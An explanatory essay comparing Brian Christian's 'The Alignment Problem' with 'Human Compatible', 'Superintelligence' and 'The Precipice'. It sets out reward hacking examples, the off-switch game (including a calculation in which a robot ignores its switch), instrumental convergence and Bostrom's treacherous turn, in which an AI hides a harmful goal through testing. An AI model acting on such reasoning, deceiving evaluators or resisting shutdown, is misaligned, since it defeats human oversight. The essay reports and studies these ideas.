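# Brian Christian's "The Alignment Problem" compared with "Human Compatible", "Superintelligence" and "The Precipice"

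## What Christian's book covers and how it differs in design from the other three

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what people want rather than a flawed statement of it. A programmer has to give the system something it can calculate with, such as past examples to copy or a score to raise, and it may copy the examples or raise the score very well without doing what she had in mind. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about the gap between the purpose people put into a machine and the purpose they really desire. The American writer Brian Christian named his 2020 book after the researchers' term for that gap. In a passage that the study guide SuperSummary reproduces, he ranks the problem among the "most central and most urgent" questions in computer science.

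Readers often compare Christian's book with three others. One is *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. He argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain, could take control of the future away from humans, and that people need to know how to control one before they build it.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, followed with *Human Compatible* in October 2019. He thinks his own field has been building machines the wrong way. He proposes designing them to be uncertain about the human preferences they are supposed to satisfy, according to *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), an announcement from his research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

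Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. The book is about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord treats AI as one of several such risks and argues that humanity should make reducing them a priority.

Christian studied computer science and philosophy, and *The Alignment Problem*, published on 6 October 2020, was his third book on computing and human life. He argues that machine-learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) already fail to do what people want, and that a new field of research has begun to address the problem. Christian reports on that field, and his own opinions are harder to find than those of Bostrom, Russell and Ord, who each defend a thesis.

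### Prophecy, Agency and Normativity

The book has nine chapters in three parts. The first part, "Prophecy", covers systems that classify or predict. Christian starts with the history of the neural network, a program built from layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Walter Pitts, a homeless teenager, and Warren McCulloch, the neurologist who took him in, worked out the idea in the early 1940s. Christian then describes photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, language models that absorbed stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, and face recognition that worked badly on women of colour. Most of these failures began with the data. A system trained on few examples of a group, for instance, tends to work badly for that group.

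"Agency" turns to systems that act, and mainly to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer supplies a reward function, which defines success by assigning points to outcomes. Christian traces the idea back to psychology and B. F. Skinner, who waited in vain for a pigeon to swipe at a ball, then succeeded within minutes by rewarding anything that faintly resembled a swipe.

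He also follows it into neuroscience. In a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), he explained one method with a weather forecast. Someone who on Monday gives Friday an 80 percent chance of rain, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60 percent, can learn from the change without waiting for Friday. Programmers had already built learning systems on this principle when Peter Dayan and his colleagues recognised the same pattern in recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys.

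"Normativity", the last part, covers how a system could pursue goals that nobody can write down. One approach is imitation, which a student used in the early 1990s to teach a vehicle to steer itself from Pittsburgh to Lake Erie. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour. In a third, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in about an hour by repeatedly picking which of two clips looked more like one. The part ends with machines that detect their own uncertainty and hold back. Christian had planned a tenth chapter, on what a system should do when the people it serves want different things, but dropped it because the book was already some 18 months late.

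### Three present-day cases

The oldest case dates from the mid-1990s, when a project across several institutions tested whether machine learning could identify pneumonia patients at high risk of dying, so that they could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset, the networks scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced readable if-then rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death than other patients.

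Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The records used to train the model included patients' conditions, examinations, test results and whether they survived, but not their treatment. In those records, asthma predicts survival. If a hospital used that prediction to decide whom to admit, it would send asthmatic patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate, and the prediction would no longer be true for them.

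Nobody was harmed. The researchers reasoned that if the rule-based system had learned the asthma pattern, the neural network had surely learned it too. They knew several ways to correct for asthma, but they could not read the network to find out what else it had learned. Perhaps it also rated pregnant women as low risk because they, too, might get prompt treatment. They chose logistic regression instead, because a person can find the weight on asthma and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma effect appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed protective. On this data, the readable model ranked patients slightly better than the opaque methods they compared it with.

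In the second case, the reward was at fault. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would be a good enough measure of winning. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

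Christian has a similar story about a bicycle. In the 1990s, Danish researchers gave a simulated cyclist points for progress towards a destination, and found it riding in tight circles. It earned points on half of each circle and lost none on the other half. Deducting points for movement in the wrong direction would have closed that loophole, but designers who close one often find another. The boat is only a toy example, and its fault was plain to anyone who watched, but it is still used as an illustration. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025), a research talk, opens with it.

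The third case is the hardest because the people involved could not agree on what the system should have done. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, against whether they reoffended over the next two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants as low risk.

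Northpointe (later renamed equivant), the company behind COMPAS, replied in *Response to ProPublica* that its scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend, so by that measure a rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

Both sides had their figures right, as Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. These quantities are tied together:

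FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Broward data, the reoffending rate *p* was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Suppose that in both groups, 60 percent of the people a tool flagged reoffended, and the tool missed 35 percent of reoffenders. The formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. The gap comes from the different reoffending rates, and better programming could not remove it while keeping the other two numbers equal across the groups.

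Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions. A given score must mean the same chance of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in each group, and so must people who do not reoffend. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

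It does not settle which kind of fairness a court should want, or make the inputs reliable, since "reoffending" in this data means a new arrest, which is only a proxy for a new crime. In the boat race, everyone knew what the right behaviour was and the designers failed to specify it, whereas with COMPAS somebody has to choose between definitions of fairness that each sound reasonable.

### The gap, the bet and the method

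Christian began full-time work on the book in 2016. He told Wiblin and Harris that two earlier books had each pulled a fire alarm. Bostrom's warned about long-term existential risk, and *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, warned about the harm that scoring algorithms do now. Christian wanted to tell "what comes after we've broken the glass and pulled the red handle", which meant showing researchers at work on the problem. He also thought that public debate about AI included too little teaching, so the book is also a crash course in machine learning.

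Christian based this plan on a hunch that people working on fairness and transparency in present-day systems and people working on the long-term safety of advanced AI were engaged in the same project, because both groups want machine-learning systems to do what people want. In his view, this is true for both a parole formula with six parameters and a language model with 100 billion. About half of the people he talked to agreed. Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, supported the idea early on and told him that the two problems were closely related even at a technical level.

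Christian's best evidence is probably a 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. The car's software kept switching its label for her between cyclist and pedestrian, and each time it recalculated her path from scratch. As far as Christian understood, its training data also contained no one crossing outside a crosswalk. The crash illustrates both the fairness researchers' complaint about people missing from the data and the safety researchers' complaint about machines that continue at speed when uncertainty should make them brake.

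The doubters also had a case. COMPAS and the pneumonia model only produce a number, and a person decides what to do with it. Bostrom's fears concern systems that make plans and might resist correction, and repairing a risk score may not teach anyone much about those. Christian said in 2021 that his view had "aged well", and pointed to researchers from the two camps writing papers together. Those papers show that the camps had begun to cooperate, but not that they share one problem. His figure of "about half" comes from his recollection of conversations, not from a survey.

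Christian drew his material from four years of research and roughly one hundred interviews with machine-learning researchers, as he told Polhemus (2020) in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning*. He chose to tell a series of stories and let readers reach the conclusion themselves, rather than argue for it. He deliberately put the familiar harms first, as an "on-ramp" for people who had never given much thought to self-driving cars, let alone to machines as capable as humans. A reader who accepts that a program trained on the wrong data can help put someone in jail may find it easier to imagine worse harms.

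Bayesian Investor's *The Alignment Problem* (2021), a blog review of Christian's book, begins with doubts about the book's focus on existing AI, since most writers who share that focus miss the scale of the possible catastrophe. The blogger came to think that Christian's arrangement of cases nudges readers to ask whether today's mistakes are signs of a much larger problem.

Christian was not much interested in interviewing people who think advanced AI is impossible or very far off, and he reasoned that people who aren't worried wouldn't read the book anyway. So the book does not present and answer the best objections in a sustained argument. Christian also had ties to the field he describes. CHAI's *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) calls him a "longstanding CHAI participant" and names sixteen of the centre's researchers whose work he features, including Russell. After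 he wrote the book, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, recommended a contract of $60,859 to help promote it.

Christian's book can't have been an answer to *Human Compatible* or *The Precipice*, the two that came out shortly before it. He delivered the manuscript to his editor in October 2019, the month *Human Compatible* appeared. Copy-editing followed in January 2020 and typesetting in March, the month *The Precipice* appeared, and by then he could replace a piece of text only with another that fit the same space. He did know Russell's ideas well. The two had been talking since at least 2014, and Christian had evidently seen *Human Compatible* before its release, since CHAI's announcement of the book carries his advance praise. He also interviewed Ord.

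The early deadline shows most in Christian's coverage of language models. He concentrated on word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. He told Wiblin and Harris that if he were starting again, he would say more about transformer models, such as GPT-3, which had since overtaken it.

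## Russell's "Human Compatible": one proposed solution beside a survey of many

Russell thinks most AI research makes the same mistake. Somebody writes down an objective first, and the machine then pursues it. Russell calls this the standard model. In reinforcement learning the machine maximises a reward, in statistics it minimises a loss, and in control theory it minimises a cost. Rohin Shah (2019), then a graduate student at CHAI, Russell's own centre, devoted a special issue of the *Alignment Newsletter* to *Human Compatible*. He writes that under the standard model, a machine is intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, whether or not achieving them would do anyone any good.

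Russell compares the designers of such machines to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold without thinking of his food or his daughter. Programmers can keep adding to the list of things a machine should take into account, but the list will still be incomplete. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), a researcher recalls getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stalled. The cars were programmed to avoid contact with moving objects, and they had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind.

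People can tow a stalled car, but a more capable machine might prevent them from switching it off, because almost any fixed goal gives it a reason to stay on. It would need only a task that it can't finish once it is off, not a survival instinct. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He compares humanity's prospects to those of gorillas, whose existence now depends on the whims of a more intelligent species. In 2019 he thought such machines still required several conceptual breakthroughs, and he did not claim to know when they would come.

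He proposes three principles for the people who design AI:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. The second principle is unusual because engineers normally treat uncertainty about the goal as a defect. Russell expects that uncertainty to make a machine ask questions and accept correction.

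### Inferring goals from behaviour

The third principle needs a method, and Russell had been working on one since the 1990s. He had noticed that people walk in much the same way across cultures and periods, and he suspected that walking optimises something, though he could not say what. That question led him to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

Inferring a person's goals can be easier than copying their behaviour. A system that learns to drive by imitation needs examples of every kind of merge and overtaking manoeuvre, but a driver's goals are few: to hit nothing, go forward and keep to the speed limit. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng tried the idea in a simplified driving simulator at Stanford in the 2000s. Their system first inferred the goal, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to work out how to reach it. A few years later a Stanford team did the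 same with a physical model helicopter. A system that imitated the human pilot would have learned his botched stunts, but Christian told Wiblin and Harris that this one could work out what the pilot had been attempting and fly it better than he could.

People's behaviour can also be a poor guide to their preferences. A system watching an alcoholic could conclude that he wants to drink. Christian knows someone with an alcohol addiction whose social media feed had learned to show drinks because the person's eyes lingered on them. Russell himself discusses such difficulties, including that people's preferences change and that the self that lives through an experience may want something different from the self that remembers it. He thinks the third principle will need help from psychology and neuroscience.

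*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the principles into a game for one human and one robot. Both players score points by the human's reward function, which only she knows. If she wants coffee, the robot earns points when she drinks it and none for drinking it itself. Older versions of inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In this game she can score more by teaching, for instance by giving an informative demonstration, and the robot can score more by combining learning with action. Russell now calls this an assistance game.

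### The off-switch game

Russell's claim that an uncertain machine will accept being turned off rests on a second, simpler game. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or press the switch.

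Suppose a household robot is considering whether to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 0.6 probability that its owner would be glad, a gain of 10 for her, and a 0.4 probability that the box holds something she needs, a loss of 15. Throwing the box out at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 on average. If the robot waits, and the owner knows what is in the box, she will let the robot throw it out only if she doesn't need the contents, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

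Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other moves, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad result. Waiting is like getting free, reliable advice, which cannot lower the expected value of a decision. Waiting helps only because the human's choice depends on what is good for her. If lightning were equally likely to trip the switch whether the result would be good or bad, the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch exposed.

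The result can change, though, when people make mistakes. Suppose the robot has learned more about its owner and now puts the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1, while she gives the wrong answer one time in five. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 7.5. Waiting is worth less, 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 15 = 6.9, mostly because she sometimes forbids things she would have liked. A robot that maximises her expected benefit should now ignore the switch.

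| Robot's odds (good, bad) | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 7.5 | 9 | 6.9 |

The robot should consult the same careless owner at the first odds but not at the second, where it should wait only if she errs less than about one time in seven. The paper uses a more forgiving model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but reaches a similar conclusion. Its example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the passenger a big red off switch. In the limiting case, a robot that is completely certain of its goal has reason to defer only to someone who never errs.

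Designers cannot avoid this problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more deferential but less helpful, and the loss of helpfulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the machine's beliefs are wrong

In both calculations the robot's probabilities were correct. If it believes 0.9 and 0.1 when the truth is 0.6 and 0.4, it acts at once and gets 0 on average, although waiting for even the careless owner would have brought 3.6. Ryan Carey made this objection to the whole approach in a paper that Shah summarises. An off switch is meant for when everything else has failed, so it should work even if the machine is wrong about what people want. This is probably the most damaging objection to the off-switch result, because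 people most need to turn a machine off when its beliefs are badly mistaken.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a related problem, which he calls fully updated deference. A machine that keeps learning about human preferences eventually has nothing more to learn. It then pursues its best estimate of them much as an ordinary machine pursues a fixed goal, and has the same reasons to resist shutdown. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that sets out to cover the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour while still unsure what that colour is.

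Shah does not think this objection works against a machine whose beliefs are right. By the time such a machine has learned everything it can, it should know that people don't like being killed. So both objections depend on whether designers can give a machine a good enough range of hypotheses at the start. Scott Alexander's 2020 review of *Human Compatible*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, takes an example from the book in which a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered a difference between days cannot learn this from any amount of evidence, while one that considers every possible difference never learns anything general.

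Russell's answer is to rule nothing out, start with simple hypotheses and add complicated ones when the simple ones fail. He admits that there is no working example. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation, and he does not see how it would handle preferences that change. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys less than it should if its model omits something the person cares about, and more if the model includes irrelevant features. It therefore suggests that designers who want to err towards obedience include too many features rather than too few.

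### The same ideas in Christian's book

Christian covers nearly all of this, and Russell appears in his book as one researcher among many. In SuperSummary's outline of the last three chapters, Russell puzzles over how people walk, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joins his Berkeley laboratory in 2013 and works on the cooperative version. An earlier chapter, on imitation, describes how Stéphane Ross, a student at Carnegie Mellon, tried in 2009 to train a network to play a racing game from recordings of his own driving. He drove well, so the recordings contained no examples of recovering from a mistake, and the network's small errors grew into large ones. He fixed this with an interactive method that let the network also learn from its mistakes.

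Learning from preferences suits tasks that nobody can demonstrate. A program learned to do a simulated backflip from about 900 human comparisons of its attempts. After each choice, it updated its estimate of what the person was rewarding, then trained to score higher on that estimate. Christian found the result very encouraging, but he doubted that anyone could scale the method up to the point of showing people two imaginary front pages from 2030 and asking which world looked happier.

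A third group of researchers tries to limit a machine's impact on the world, whatever its goal is. Impact is hard to define. In one joke from the field, an AI cures a patient's cancer and then kills him, so that the world ends up as it would have been without the cure. Stuart Armstrong suggested listing millions of measurable facts and penalising any unrequested change to them. Alex Turner proposed picking a few goals at random and checking whether each action leaves them achievable. In small simulated worlds, this stops an agent from smashing a vase even though nobody has told it that vases matter. An impact limit might therefore still help when a machine has the wrong idea of what people want, which is the most serious problem for Russell's scheme. Christian said in 2021 that the evidence so far came from toy environments.

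Christian's favourite example of uncertainty about goals comes from Berkeley too. In inverse reward design, a machine treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted. Designers test a reward function in particular surroundings, so it reveals little about what they want elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors imagined an agent that is trained to collect gold among dirt and grass and then encounters lava. Its reward function gives lava no penalty, but any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in training. The missing penalty therefore doesn't show that the designer considered lava harmless, and a cautious agent goes around it. Shah points out that the same agent would also avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one before.

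Christian was at first very excited by the idea of machines that doubt their goals, but then saw that such machines could defer to people too much or too little. A driver reaching for a drink might hit the autopilot's off button with her elbow. The car probably shouldn't obey, because nobody would be steering. But a car that can overrule its driver for her own good might also do so when she means to turn the autopilot off. Christian calls this a tightrope. How far a machine should defer depends on how often the person errs, and researchers have only rudimentary models of that.

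In his review of "Human Compatible", Shah agreed with Russell's change of definition but spent most of his opinion on disagreements. Russell assumes that powerful AI will need new ideas about planning and common sense, whereas Shah thought learning alone might produce it. In that case designers would also face the inner alignment problem, in which a trained system ends up with a different goal from the one it was trained on. Shah found little to dispute in Christian's book, which he likened to a well-organised literature survey that is also fun to read. He singled out its histories of how researchers arrived at their ideas.

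One of those histories relates to what Shah found missing from Russell's book. Christian describes simulated creatures that evolved a liking for trees, where they could hide from predators. As they learned during their lives, they became so good at staying among the trees that they starved there. Evolution had selected them for survival but left them with a different goal, which helped them survive until they became too good at pursuing it. Russell follows a single line of argument, so he has less room for problems outside it.

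Alexander admired Russell's book for making superintelligence sound normal. He thought Russell did this by starting with familiar complaints about AI, such as biased algorithms and social media that radicalises its users, and then adding that future systems would go wrong in the same way. This approach made Alexander nervous because he thought the evidence for several of the complaints was thin, and people who remember false alarms may ignore a real one. The same objection could apply to Christian, who spends far longer on present harms. His main cases are less open to it, since most of them had already happened and he reports them in detail.

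### More than one person

The off-switch game involves only one human, and Shah goes through the options Russell considers for a world with many. If everybody has a machine loyal to its owner, selfish people gain an advantage. For example, if Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan, her assistant might make Ivan even later. Laws could forbid this, but a very capable machine would find loopholes. If the machines instead served all of humanity equally, they would leave their owners to help the people who are worst off, in Russell's example those in Somalia, so nobody would buy one. Shah was less worried about loopholes, because people who all had such machines might keep penalising one another's bad behaviour as they do now.

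In a 2021 interview with Christian, Robert Wiblin complained that books on the technical problem stop before the messy politics and conflict that follow it. Russell alludes to these near the end of his book without fully grappling with them. Christian had just described climate change as an alignment problem, in which societies maximised profit and GDP and left sea level out of the reward function. He conceded the point when Wiblin replied that everyone has known about that error for ages, and that it persists because some groups benefit from it and win the political fights.

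Christian's unwritten tenth chapter would have covered social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. He became curious about it when he saw Bostrom reading a textbook on the subject at Oxford in 2016 or 2017. In the middle of the last century, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of ranking three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every set of voters. This obstacle would remain even if a machine could infer exactly what each person wants. Christian called the subject "maybe the next frontier", which is fair, but readers learn little about it from either book.

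### Assistance games and the training that laboratories chose

Companies that build large language models adopted the method used in the backflip experiment. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to score well on those predictions. This roughly follows Russell's third principle, since the information comes from human choices. It mostly leaves out the second, because training pushes the chatbot towards a high score without requiring the finished network to represent its objective, let alone be uncertain about it.

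In 2021, Christian also noted that alignment papers tend to imagine a person, H, who builds a robot, R. But people use GPT-3 through an interface that OpenAI can cut off, and they cannot retrain it at will, so it is hard to say whether H is the user or OpenAI. Russell had written that "we would be toast" if we had to control a highly intelligent machine that arrived as a finished black box, a description that comes uncomfortably close to today's large networks.

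In a 2022 essay for *Daedalus*, Russell predicted that the standard model would become steadily less tenable in real applications, and in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he was still proposing assistance games. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) continues related theoretical work. It describes a robot designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals, whatever those are. The robot accounts for human error, which gives it a reason to ask for confirmation. It also commits in advance to certain responses, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

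Others want AI to defer to humans without relying on the theory of preferences. Max Harms's proposal, which Wiblin has summarised, is to train an AI to accept human control as its only aim, with no other values that could give it a reason to resist. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that this kind of training tends to produce brittle substitutes for deference, which look right in training but go subtly wrong in new situations. A system could then pass all its developers' shutdown tests and still resist shutdown in a situation they hadn't thought of.

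## Bostrom's "Superintelligence" and Ord's "The Precipice": how much to say about extinction

*Superintelligence* is best known for its warning that an AI could pass every test and later turn on people. Bostrom argues for this through a chain of premises, several of which he had already defended in papers.

Bostrom starts from the claim that a machine can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and that skill can serve any end. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human values, which are far more complicated.

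Bostrom argues that a machine could outthink humanity and still not see that counting sand is pointless. He draws on an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan his week brilliantly. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

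Bostrom then argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. He calls this instrumental convergence. An agent can usually do more for its final goal if it still exists, if nobody has changed that goal, and if it has plenty of energy, money and computing power. Russell makes the same point with his robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Survival is only a means, though, so software that can copy itself might give up one copy as long as another carries on with the same goal.

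The paperclip example combines these ideas. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagines well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. It resists any attempt to change that goal, because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. It does this without hostility toward people, who are not part of its goal.

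The example also depends on a machine that nobody can stop. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's central argument, lists as a separate premise that a superintelligence would have the means to bring every resource on Earth, including humans, under its control. Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome, which is a weaker claim than saying it will happen. In 2003 he also thought that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, which would leave people very little time to correct a mistake.

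People would presumably test such a machine before releasing it. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book, Bostrom tells a story in which they do. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill innocent people, so engineers make the systems smarter, and they have fewer accidents. Everyone concludes from this experience that smarter AI is safer. Then a team develops a more general AI, watches its behavior keep improving in a closed test environment, and releases it.

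But an AI with a harmful goal would have behaved well in those tests too, since its makers would otherwise have altered it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough, it has no reason to keep pretending. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the treacherous turn. The AI doesn't have to have planned it from the start. Suppose its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers and earns money until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still too weak to get away with that, it keeps the idea to itself.

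### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. A podcast interview with Garfinkel about the classic arguments for AI risk came out in 2020. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he wrote that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety a high priority.

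Part of his objection is about speed. If narrow systems slowly become more general, people will meet the problems first in weaker machines and be better prepared for the stronger ones. He also objects to treating possible minds as probable ones. The orthogonality thesis is about which machines could exist, while engineers build particular machines and correct them as they go. Nobody could sell a cleaning robot that throws out the furniture, so its makers would have to improve its understanding of what people want along with its other abilities.

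One reader replied that even fairly gradual progress might leave a single system far enough ahead to take control. Bostrom's defenders can also appeal to the treacherous turn. If an AI learns to hide its goals early enough, years of gradual development won't reveal them. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether people notice that a system has the wrong goal before the system becomes good at hiding it.

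Garfinkel also thought people had deferred to one another too much about the argument and had done too little after 2014 to restate it in terms of machine learning. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He remembered that a few years earlier some of them had wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning was worth starting, since advanced AI might arrive before they finished. Others in the same discussion did not remember the mood that way.

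In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (2023), Garfinkel still lists AI systems getting out of control among the ways AI could do lasting harm, along with automation that weakens democracy and a higher risk of war. He doubts that anyone living through the start of farming or the Industrial Revolution could have done much about the long-run results, because societies that held back lost out to those that didn't. Among the risks from AI, he thinks safety failures are the most likely exception, where people could change the long-run results.

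### Ord's estimates

Ord bases his main AI scenario in *The Precipice* on the one Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. He estimates a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century. His estimate for all existential risks combined is 1 in 6.

| Risk over the next century | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Ord's view of the change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
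| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | |

These figures roughly add up to Ord's total. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent, or a little more than 1 in 6. AI accounts for over half of that risk.

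Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI is a personal judgement. He starts from the view, common among experts, that there is about an even chance of machines outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. If nearly all the risk comes from such machines, 1 in 10 overall implies about a 1 in 5 chance that building them ends in catastrophe. The 1 in 5 estimate rests on how hard he thinks alignment is and how well he expects people to respond, since no data can supply it.

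Ord warns readers not to treat his estimates as objective or precise, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, was surprised that the range was so narrow, given how little anyone knows. Aird also could not tell what the 1 in 10 covers. Ord mostly discusses an AI that seizes control, but he also mentions people misusing powerful systems and a slow handover of decisions to machines. If his figure leaves those out, his estimate of the total danger from AI should be higher.

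*Critical review of The Precipice* argues that it matters whether the true figure for AI is 10 percent or 2, even though either is far too high. Ord's main thesis is that humanity is passing through a short period of uniquely high risk, and a much lower figure for AI would remove much of his support for it.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his estimates had changed much. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values. Language models had since replaced them, and these were trained on an enormous amount of text about how people treat one another and what others think of it. So the challenge had shifted from giving a machine enough information about ethics to making it care. Language models also weren't agents by nature, though he expected people to turn them into agents, as developers have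 since done.

Ord was very worried about the race between the largest technology companies, which he thought would push laboratories into riskier releases. He counted it as good news that governments had begun to take the danger seriously, and he called the overall picture for AI mixed.

### Christian's restraint

Christian gives no estimate of the risk. He writes that a "growing chorus" within the AI community believes this could literally be how the world ends, if people aren't careful enough, but he doesn't say whether he agrees. He mentions the treacherous turn only a handful of times, and briefly. He interviewed Ord and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill, another leading figure in effective altruism, but he cites them mainly on moral uncertainty, the question of how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right. A reader could finish the book without learning that Ord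 puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10.

The dates partly explain this, since Christian handed in his manuscript five months before *The Precipice* came out. They don't explain why he held back his own opinion, because *Superintelligence* had been out for years.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, noticed the gap in April 2021. He came to respect the book much more than he had expected, despite his early doubts about its focus on present-day AI. But he found it hard to tell whether Christian had a view on how serious the threat was, writing, "Presumably it's serious enough to write a book about?"

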